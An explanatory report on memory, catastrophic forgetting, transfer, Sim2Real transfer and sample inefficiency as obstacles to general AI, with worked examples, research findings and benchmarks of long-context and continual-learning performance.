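# Memory, transfer learning, Sim2Real transfer and sample inefficiency as obstacles to general AI

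## What are the four obstacles, and where did the list come from?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, on examples. Since about 2012 it has produced most of the field's best-known systems, including image recognisers, game players, chatbots and many robot controllers. People inside and outside the field have long argued that it falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. They make four recurring complaints: trained models do not keep learning from experience, they carry skills over to new tasks unreliably, robots trained in a simulator fail in the real world, and learning of any kind takes far more data than a person would need. Researchers disagree on how serious these problems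 are. All four stem at least partly from the way a network learns.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed function, often one that replaces negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense.

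Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, and that measure is the loss. Take a toy network with a single weight *w*, which predicts *y* by multiplying *w* by the input *x*. Suppose that *w* is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The prediction is 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it comes to 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss as *w* changes, 2 × (*wx* − *y*) × *x*, which here is −16, so a larger *w* would mean a smaller loss. Gradient descent takes a step downhill:

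new *w* = old *w* − (learning rate × slope)

With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* moves from 1 to 2.6, the prediction rises to 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. More steps bring *w* closer to 3. A large language model has billions of weights, but the step is essentially the same. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the layers.

Two features of this procedure cause much of the trouble. Each step is usually small and based only on the current examples, so a network that starts from random weights needs a great many steps. Training on each example also adjusts the same weights, so new training can overwrite what the network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

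Developers train a modern language model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses broad data such as web text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data, such as good answers to customers' questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses trial and error instead of right answers. The system acts and receives a reward, such as a game score or a point for code that passes its tests, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Then the developers normally freeze the weights and release the model.

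A frozen model can still adapt in one way, through in-context learning. If a user types in the rules of an invented card game, the model may well follow them, even though its weights haven't changed. This learning lasts only while the text remains in the context window, the largest amount of input the model can take in at once.

### The four obstacles and how they connect

The memory obstacle is a lack of continual learning, which is the ability to make lasting improvements from experience that arrives over time without losing earlier abilities. A new office assistant who hears on Monday that a client prefers phone calls still remembers it on Friday, but a model with frozen weights can use that fact on Friday only if an outside system puts it back into the model's context.

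Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. Someone who can drive a car can drive a van after a few minutes of practice. Neural networks often benefit less than people do from what they have already learned, and earlier learning sometimes makes them worse at a new task (negative transfer). They can also fail at a familiar task when the situations they encounter in use differ from those in training (distribution shift).

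Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who has seen one hedgehog will recognise the next, while an image network trained from scratch may need hundreds or thousands of labelled photographs.

In Sim2Real transfer, a robot learns a policy in simulation and then uses it in the real world. Differences between the simulator and the world, called the reality gap, make the policy perform worse. A teenager who has driven only in a video game has the same problem when first driving a real car.

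A hypothetical household robot that has to load a dishwasher runs into all four obstacles. Its developers have already taught it to fold laundry, but little of that carries over, so it needs a lot of practice at the new task. Practice in a real kitchen is slow and breaks plates, so the developers build a simulated kitchen where thousands of virtual robots can practice all night for the price of the electricity. The simulator gets some things wrong, such as how a wet glass slips between rubber fingers, and the robot that did well in simulation breaks glasses in its owner's home. The owner shows it how to hold a stem. The robot may manage for the rest of the session, while the demonstration is still in its context, but its weights haven't changed, so it breaks another glass the next week.

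The chain also runs in reverse. A robot that could learn a task from ten attempts would have little need of a simulator, and one that remembered corrections could close much of the reality gap while working. Progress on one obstacle may therefore reduce the others. But the obstacles can also occur separately. A chatbot that helps with tax returns has no Sim2Real problem because it uses no simulator, yet its users still have to repeat last month's corrections.

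### Where the list came from

The grouping of four is loose. Sample inefficiency and transfer learning have the clearest origins, in work by cognitive scientists who compared neural networks with people. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) bases its case on two tests, one of which is handwriting. The standard dataset of handwritten digits has 6,000 training images for each digit, and the best networks of the time misread only 0.2 per cent of new images, close to human accuracy. But a person can learn an unfamiliar character from a single example, and then draw new versions of it and pick out its parts.

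The other test was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a reinforcement learning system from the company DeepMind, trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 83 and 96 per cent of the gamer's score. After its first two hours of play, however, the version that reached 83 per cent was below 3.5 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for random play. Two of the researchers behind the paper watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the gamer after at most 20 minutes of practice.

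Frostbite also illustrated poor transfer. DeepMind had trained a fresh network for each of 49 games, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another. According to Lake and colleagues, even changing the colour of the objects on screen would ruin the network's play until someone retrained it.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite after years of other games and problems, while the DQN begins with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and "that is the secret to their success". It is a good reply, but it means the 924 hours partly measure transfer, which accounts for a large part of the human advantage in data. The figure is also dated, because the developers of today's language models do not start each task from random weights. They use pretraining to try to supply the missing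 background.

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned such observations into a list of ten challenges in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). The first two were that deep learning is "data hungry" and has "limited capacity for transfer". He illustrated the first with the invented word *schmister*, meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, but the networks of the time had no way to learn from a verbal definition (today's chatbots do it easily, in context).

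For transfer, Marcus relied more on experiments. Researchers at the company Vicarious took an RL system that had mastered the brick-breaking game Breakout and found that it failed after small changes, such as a paddle at a different height or a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading comprehension test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Marcus took both results to show that the models had learned surface patterns rather than concepts like "wall". The results do show that high scores in training conditions were a poor guide to performance in slightly different ones.

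Marcus's list of ten had no separate entry for memory or simulation, though he remarked in passing that robots generally failed to carry abstract plans into new environments. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) summarises the list, and the entry closest to continual learning in its summary is that deep learning "presumes a largely stable world". It also likens the list to a survey from an earlier round of the argument by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI. Forbus, in an OECD volume, came closer to the memory problem by contrasting human learning, which is incremental, with deep learning, which "requires its training data all at once". The three main limits he named were brittleness, data efficiency and the difficulty of explaining errors.

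Cremer (2021), in *Deep limitations?*, collected 40 proposed limitations from interviews with 25 experts. The interviews took place in 2019 and early 2020, before the first of the very large language models. The experts included machine learning researchers, philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists and neuroscientists, and Cremer chose them to get a variety of arguments. She did not rank the limitations or check whether they were real, and some of them overlap.

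Her more useful finding is that optimists and pessimists often disagreed over the same open questions, such as whether networks generalise well enough to justify hope. Optimists were impressed by performance on test data and expected more data and computing power to bring new skills. Pessimists thought that each new feature would require a disproportionate amount of extra data, and that only new algorithms could change this. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) treated better data efficiency as an advance that could give early warning of much more capable AI. If the need for so much data is what holds the systems back, removing it would matter a great deal.

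### A score of zero for memory

Memory became central to the discussion once chatbots had become good at much else. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed that an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They gave each ability a weight of 10 per cent and described tasks to test it, many adapted from tests for people. A system that scored 100 per cent would be an AGI.

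Their scores for two OpenAI models, in percentage points, were these:

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
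| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score doubled in two years, but the storage score did not change. To test storage, a tester gives the model a 3,000-word story, a made-up cipher with a name, or an instruction to always use the Oxford comma. The tester then checks whether the model has retained it in a new session, after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, with external tools such as internet search switched off. People grade the results, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals. The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025 and cannot be assumed to apply to later ones.

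The result depends on whether the test allows substitutes for memory. Developers were already using long contexts and document retrieval this way, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded them. They call them "capability contortions", strengths that cover for a missing ability, and argue that long contexts take a lot of computing power and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who cares only whether the assistant remembers the cipher could reasonably allow these substitutes.

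Critics have mostly objected to how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, disputed the equal weights and asked whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Such a system could still score 90 per cent on the original scale. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the condition as a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the whole profile with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries other averages, including the geometric mean, which multiplies scores together and so falls sharply when one of them is near zero. GPT-5's subscores for working memory have an arithmetic mean of 43.8 out of 100 and a geometric mean of 1.9. How far a model is from AGI therefore depends heavily on whether strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another, which testing cannot determine.

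### An obstacle to what?

AGI has no agreed definition, and whether a shortcoming counts as an obstacle depends on the definition used. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators or sensors. A system could therefore score 100 per cent on their scale without being able to control a robot, and the reality gap would not be an obstacle. One version of an older standard, high-level machine intelligence, requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work such as plumbing, so Sim2Real transfer, or some substitute for it, becomes essential. Cremer gave her interviewees a different version, which required only that a system match average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

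The Hendrycks definition measures sample efficiency only after a model's release, so the amount of data used to train it before then doesn't affect its score. The storage tests present a story or a face once or a few times, and another test allows fewer than 15 errors in working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback, so a model that learned slowly after release would fail them. GPT-5 scored zero on the card-sorting test.

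OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined general AI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A product could in principle earn that much and still have all four shortcomings.

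## Why does learning something new erase what a network knew?

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one, such as 1 + 6 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After ten rounds it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth it was zero.

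People also forget old material when they learn something new, but more gradually than networks do. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) compares the result with an older experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered with the old ones, but the volunteers lost the old pairs gradually.

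The difference comes from the network's shared weights. A computer that keeps sums in a table can add a row without touching the others, but changing a network's weights to correct one answer can alter many others. Sharing weights also makes networks useful, because it lets them apply what they learned from some examples to similar ones. French calls this sharing the root cause of both the ability to generalize and the forgetting, so a remedy has to limit forgetting while preserving that ability.

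### Forgetting with two weights

A model with two weights can show the effect. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is 0, so the output for B is just *w*₁, which is still 1.

Gradient descent on B raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because *w*₂ doesn't affect the error on B. The weights are now (3, 1), and B is solved, but the output for A has gone from 2 to 4.

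The model was large enough for both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 2 for A and 3 for B. Training on B alone did not find these weights because the loss included only B's error, so nothing pushed *w*₂ down as *w*₁ went up.

Alternating between the two tasks does find them. Starting from (3, 1), a turn on A lowers both weights equally until they add up to 2, at (2, 0). A turn on B then moves them to (3, 0). After the next two turns they are at (3, −0.5), then (3, −0.75), and each further pair of turns halves the remaining distance to (3, −1). Ordinary training avoids catastrophic forgetting in the same way, by shuffling all the examples together. Forgetting becomes a problem when tasks arrive one after another, as they do for any system that keeps learning while in use.

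### Replay, penalties and added capacity

Alternation is the simplest case of **replay**, which mixes old examples into the new training. Replay needs the old data, which may be private or no longer available. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also objected that the amount of data to store and replay grows with the number of tasks.

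Their alternative was a **penalty on changing important weights**, called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After task A, the algorithm records each weight's value and estimates how much A depends on it. While the network learns task B, it minimises

total loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after task A, *F*ᵢ is its importance to A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all the weights. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to A. The importance values come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the weights. Near a solution to A, it matches the curvature of A's loss, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away.

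In the two-weight example, let the loss be half the squared error. A's loss is then ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)², which has a curvature of 1 in each weight, so both importances are 1. With λ = 1, the network minimises

½(*w*₁ − 3)² + ½(*w*₁ − 1)² + ½(*w*₂ − 1)²

The second weight stays at 1 and the first stops halfway between 1 and 3. At (2, 1) the output is 3 for A and 2 for B, so both miss their targets by 1. Changing λ moves *w*₁ towards one task or the other, but the two errors always add up to 2.

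The penalty fails here because it treats each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so a rise in *w*₁ does no harm if *w*₂ falls by the same amount. The full Fisher matrix also has entries for pairs of weights. In this example, all four of its entries are 1, including the two importances *F*ᵢ. A penalty built from the full matrix is ½(change in *w*₁ + change in *w*₂)². It is zero whenever the changes cancel, so training reaches (3, −1).

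EWC normally keeps only the matrix's diagonal, which has one entry per weight. The number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of weights (*Continual Learning*, 2020), so a model with a billion weights would have a matrix with a billion billion entries.

The diagonal version can still work well in large networks. Many settings of the weights solve each task, so one that solves both the old and new tasks may lie close to the old solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this version on handwritten digits. For each new task, they applied the same shuffle to the pixels of every image. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones.

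In a test on ten Atari games, human-level play on all of them would have earned 10 points. Plain training stayed below 1 point, while EWC learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. The EWC system combined all three kinds of remedy, since it also replayed recent experience and reserved a few weights for each game. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues disturbed a trained network only in ways that their importance estimate rated as harmless, its score still fell. They concluded that the method understated the uncertainty about which weights were unimportant. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that the original derivation covered only two tasks, and that the form of the penalty is open to question for longer sequences.

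The remaining classic remedy is **added capacity**. In the two-weight model, we can add a third weight whose input is 1 during task B and 0 during task A. If we freeze the first two weights at (1, 1) and train only the new one, it settles at 2, which brings B's output to 3 and leaves A's unchanged. Some networks of the 1990s did something similar by assigning unfamiliar inputs to unused units. However, the network has to keep growing or hold units in reserve, and it needs a signal that identifies the current task.

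| Training after task A | Final weights | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B alone | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| A and B in alternation | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| B with diagonal penalty, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| B with full penalty | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| B with an added weight | (1, 1) and 2 | 2 | 3 |

### When a network stops being able to learn

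A network that trains for a long time on changing data can also lose the ability to learn new things, even when it doesn't have to retain old ones. This is called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) isolated it from forgetting using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 1,000 kinds of object, they made a long series of tasks that each required the network to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and was then tested on 200 new ones. It never had to return to an earlier task.

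The tasks did not get harder on average, so a network with intact plasticity should have done about as well on the last task as on the first. On early tasks, networks correctly classified up to 88 per cent of the test images. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The same decline occurred across many network designs and training settings.

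A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The network began with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 classes it was doing worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. The decline can therefore happen without a change of task. In reinforcement learning, the data change anyway as the robot's behaviour changes.

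Many units in the failing networks had become dormant. In a network that replaces negative results with zero, a unit can end up outputting zero for every input. The slope for its incoming weights is then also zero, so gradient descent can no longer reactivate it. Other units had become near-copies of one another, and in the robot experiments the weights had grown steadily larger.

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a little-used unit. The algorithm scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. It gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not immediately change the network's output. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the algorithm replaced about one unit in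 512 every 200 updates, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity. Simply pulling all the weights towards zero also worked well on the ImageNet tasks.

These results show that the problem is common in standard methods and that a small change can prevent it, at least in networks of this size. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which Dohare and colleagues did not test because of the cost. The researchers also note that the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. A model fine-tuned a few times may never reach the point where it does, but one that learned from its users every day for years would be closer to the 2,000-task experiment.

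Remembering more can also make a system less able to learn. Yueyang Liu of Rice University and colleagues at Stanford compared a system that could store a million past examples with one that could store a thousand, again on shuffled digits. According to Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, the system with the smaller memory did just as well on tasks that never came back. Under tighter limits on computing, the systems with larger memories became worse at learning new tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that a system with limited resources should forget whatever is unlikely to be useful again. That makes sense for a music service whose listeners' tastes change, but it is harder to apply to an office assistant, because it is hard to predict which instruction will matter next year.

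### Forgetting in language models

Fine-tuning damages language models' earlier abilities, although early experiments gave reason to hope that pretraining would prevent this. French describes experiments from the 1990s in which pretraining on a random sample from a highly regular subject eliminated catastrophic interference, because new examples then resembled what the network already knew. Language models get far more pretraining than those networks did. Studies from 2026 give a clearer idea of when fine-tuning still damages their abilities.

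How much a network forgets depends partly on its spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two small models with six million weights each. One had trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight and the other on 17,000. Both then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one had little spare capacity left, and its English got worse with every gain in Spanish.

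This matters in practice because small models are cheaper to run, and developers sometimes train them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them as capable as possible. Larger models with the same pretraining loss forgot less.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, but the model needed more steps to learn the same material. Below a certain point, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting any further. With replay, the model could train quickly without the usual forgetting.

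A language model can also produce its own replay data, since it generates text that resembles what it trained on. Marek and colleagues had a small model learn four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. When the model generated examples of the old tasks before starting each new task, and trained on them along with the new examples, it lost no accuracy on the old ones.

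They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model wrote passages like those in its pretraining data, including one on the origins of Cinderella. During fine-tuning, they penalized any change in the model's next-word probabilities on such passages, which almost completely prevented its scores from falling on three tests of science and general knowledge.

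The choice of penalty mattered. When Marek and colleagues replayed another model's pretraining data and trained on it by ordinary next-word prediction, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that it was then learning a second new body of text. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same data worked well.

This is strong evidence that learning does not have to cause forgetting, but the chat model was small and learned only one new subject. Facts that are seldom mentioned will also be rare in the model's own samples, and three general tests could fail to show that it had lost them.

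Results for larger models are more modest. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with seven to nine billion weights on a series of tasks and replayed stored examples. On a sequence of general instructions, school mathematics and then competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 52.1 without replay, 52.8 with replay at fixed intervals, and 54.5 with a schedule that favoured the examples the model was most at risk of forgetting. In a sequence of 11 tasks, replay at fixed intervals raised one model's score on school mathematics from 52.0 to 63.8 per cent, but slightly lowered its score on a set of yes-or-no questions.

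Freezing the original weights does not guarantee protection either. LoRA, a popular method, freezes them and trains a small set of added weights. Unlike the third weight in the example above, these added weights normally affect every input, old or new. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined which weights mattered after LoRA fine-tuning of a three-billion-weight model. When they trained it separately on writing summaries and completing code, the two tasks relied on largely different weights, but training it on one after the other increased the overlap, which made interference more likely. Like EWC, their method protects the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, but it measures importance differently. They report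 less forgetting than with the methods they compared it to.

A network can score poorly on an old task while still holding the knowledge the task needs. Its last layer, the head, turns the internal representation built by the earlier layers into an answer. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of classification tasks, then froze everything except the head and retrained it. This closed about three quarters of the gap between plain fine-tuning and a model trained on all the tasks together, and 96 to 99 per cent of the gap for models that had used replay or related methods.

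Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a mismatch between the head and the layers below it. Hetherington and Seidenberg had seen something similar in 1989, when networks quickly relearned material they seemed to have lost, although later work showed that this did not always happen. The user still gets the wrong answer, but repairing the network could take much less computation than training it again from the start.

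### Fast and slow memory in the brain

According to an influential theory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995, people do not forget catastrophically because the brain has two memory systems. In this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, learns new experiences quickly and then replays them to the neocortex, the outer layer, which learns slowly and mixes them with what it already stores. This replay is much like alternating between tasks A and B.

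Recordings from six mice fit parts of this account. NYU Langone Health's *Newfound 'Switchboard' Helps the Brain Form New Memories Without Forgetting Older Ones* (2026) describes cells in the hippocampus that handle incoming signals in one pattern of activity and send signals to the neocortex in another. This separation may keep the cortex stable while the hippocampus learns. These cells remain active during sleep, when replay occurs.

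The brain also seems to protect individual connections. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow larger and stay larger through later learning, and erasing them removes the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues modelled EWC on this. Inhibiting particular branches of a neuron may also let overlapping memories coexist, but this idea comes from a modelling study and still needs experimental confirmation (The Transmitter, *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’*, 2026).

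Animals may sometimes forget this way too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the first interval no faster than they had learned the second, as if the original learning had been erased. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

A language model's context window resembles the fast system in some ways, but the model normally has no counterpart to the replay that moves new facts into long-term storage.

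## Can a long context and written notes do the work of memory?

Developers mostly make up for this missing replay by giving the model text to reread. The text may be the full history of its work, passages that a search finds in that history, or notes and summaries the model wrote. The weights stay frozen in every case, so anything the model remembers has to pass through its context window. By late 2026 the best systems improved with experience in this way, though much less than a perfect learner would.

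### What a long context costs

A model uses its context through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, it calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys are for matching, and the value holds the information to pass on. When a new token arrives, the layer compares its query with the key of every earlier token, which gives each of those tokens a score. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

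share of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / Σⱼ e^(score of *j*)

The layer averages the values, weighted by these shares, and passes the result on. This is how a sentence about a client's preferences can affect a word the model writes 50 pages later.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recalculating them for every new word. The number of bytes it needs for each token is

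2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Heads are parallel copies of the matching process within a layer, and the head size is the number of entries in each key or value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, one token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take about 330 GB, while the text itself would fit in about 4 MB. For comparison, 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each take 140 GB. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own keys and values.

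Long contexts also take more computation. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons. Customers pay for some of this. The programmer Willison noted on his blog in March 2026 that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. Anthropic charged its standard price for up to a million tokens on two of its models.

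### Accuracy as the context fills

A model can have a fact in its context and still fail to use it. The formula for attention shares suggests one reason. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 7 and every other token has a score of 0. Since e⁷ is about 1,100, the relevant token gets about half of the attention among 1,000 others, but only 0.1 per cent among a million. Real models have many heads and layers, and training can teach them to give relevant tokens higher scores, so longer contexts don't have to hurt them this much.

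Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Many of these models had near-perfect scores on the usual long-context test, in which a model must find one out-of-place sentence in a long text.

A harder test, MRCR, includes eight very similar requests in a long conversation, such as requests for a poem on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third. According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had seemed almost perfect on such tests, but its context window was 256,000 tokens, so nobody could test it on longer inputs.

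Six months later, scores were much higher. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 96.3 per cent for Astra on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens and 73.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that the best models can now find a particular passage almost anywhere in a very long context.

Combining many passages is harder. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents (models that take actions with tools such as search) worked in simulated environments whose descriptions varied in length. Most models completed more than 70 per cent of the tasks when the description was 8,000 tokens long, but their accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew. From about 32,000 tokens, the gap between open models and the best commercial ones widened, until the commercial models were two to three times as accurate. In *AgentLongBench* (2026),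 which required agents to find exact entries in dense machine-generated logs, open models scored close to zero by a million tokens, while Grok-4.1 stayed above 50 points at two million.

Both tests date from early 2026, before Astra, so they may understate what the best models can now do. Still, as late as October, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) described RULER, a standard long-context test, as largely saturated for frontier models but did not say the same of OOLONG. In OOLONG, a model is given many small classification problems strung together and must answer questions about the whole set, so it has to keep track of every item instead of finding one.

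### Retrieval, notes and compaction

Even a model that used its whole context perfectly would soon fill it. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which someone reading 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish in about eight working days. Longer jobs need a way to decide what goes into the context.

**Retrieval** stores the history outside the model and searches it when needed. The system cuts the history into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request arrives, the system converts it the same way and adds the few passages with the closest numbers to the context.

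A search for stored passages that resemble a request can miss relevant ones that don't resemble it. Suppose an office assistant has stored the fact that a client prefers phone calls. A request to tell her that the contract is ready may bring up passages about contracts but not the one about phone calls, so the assistant sends an email. The problem is worse when an answer depends on many passages. If an answer needs 20 passages and the search independently finds each one 95 per cent of the time, it finds all 20 only 36 per cent of the time.

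Solving the puzzles in *AgentLongBench* required every earlier clue. Models usually did better with the full history in context than with an added memory system. One such system, MemoryOS, had a slight lead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the history grew.

With **note files**, the model decides what seems worth keeping and writes it down after a step or a task. The system later puts the file back into the context or lets the model open it. Notes are short, and people can read and correct them. But anything the model leaves out is lost, and a mistaken note can mislead it in every later session. Some critics also doubt that notes can preserve skills learned through practice.

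**Compaction** shortens the context itself. When the text reaches a set length, the model replaces it with a summary and continues working. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary together with whatever has happened since. A detail has to survive every round, so one with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

According to OpenAI, the details a coding assistant loses may include why an attempted fix failed. The assistant may then try the same fix again. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the text of earlier windows. The original details remain available, but the model still has to recognise when to look for them.

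Another approach splits a long document among several agents. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, each agent could hold only 8,000 tokens. When asked to find the most common words in a document, the agents combined their results in a way that lost information, and accuracy fell as more filler words diluted the common ones.

### Continual Learning Bench

Finding a passage in a long text is different from getting better at a job by doing it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues tried to measure this kind of improvement with *Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026. Each of its six tasks is a series of related problems with a hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and possible to learn.

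| Task | Problems | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about an unfamiliar database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to test it |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Predicting survival with a fictional disease | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival, from five biased studies |
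| Playing poker against fixed opponents | 120 | Each opponent's habits |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows in three cities |

The database contains Amazon product data with deliberately obscure labels. For example, a column called *vrf* records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 point minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A system that remembers the labels may need one query where one new to the database needs two or three.

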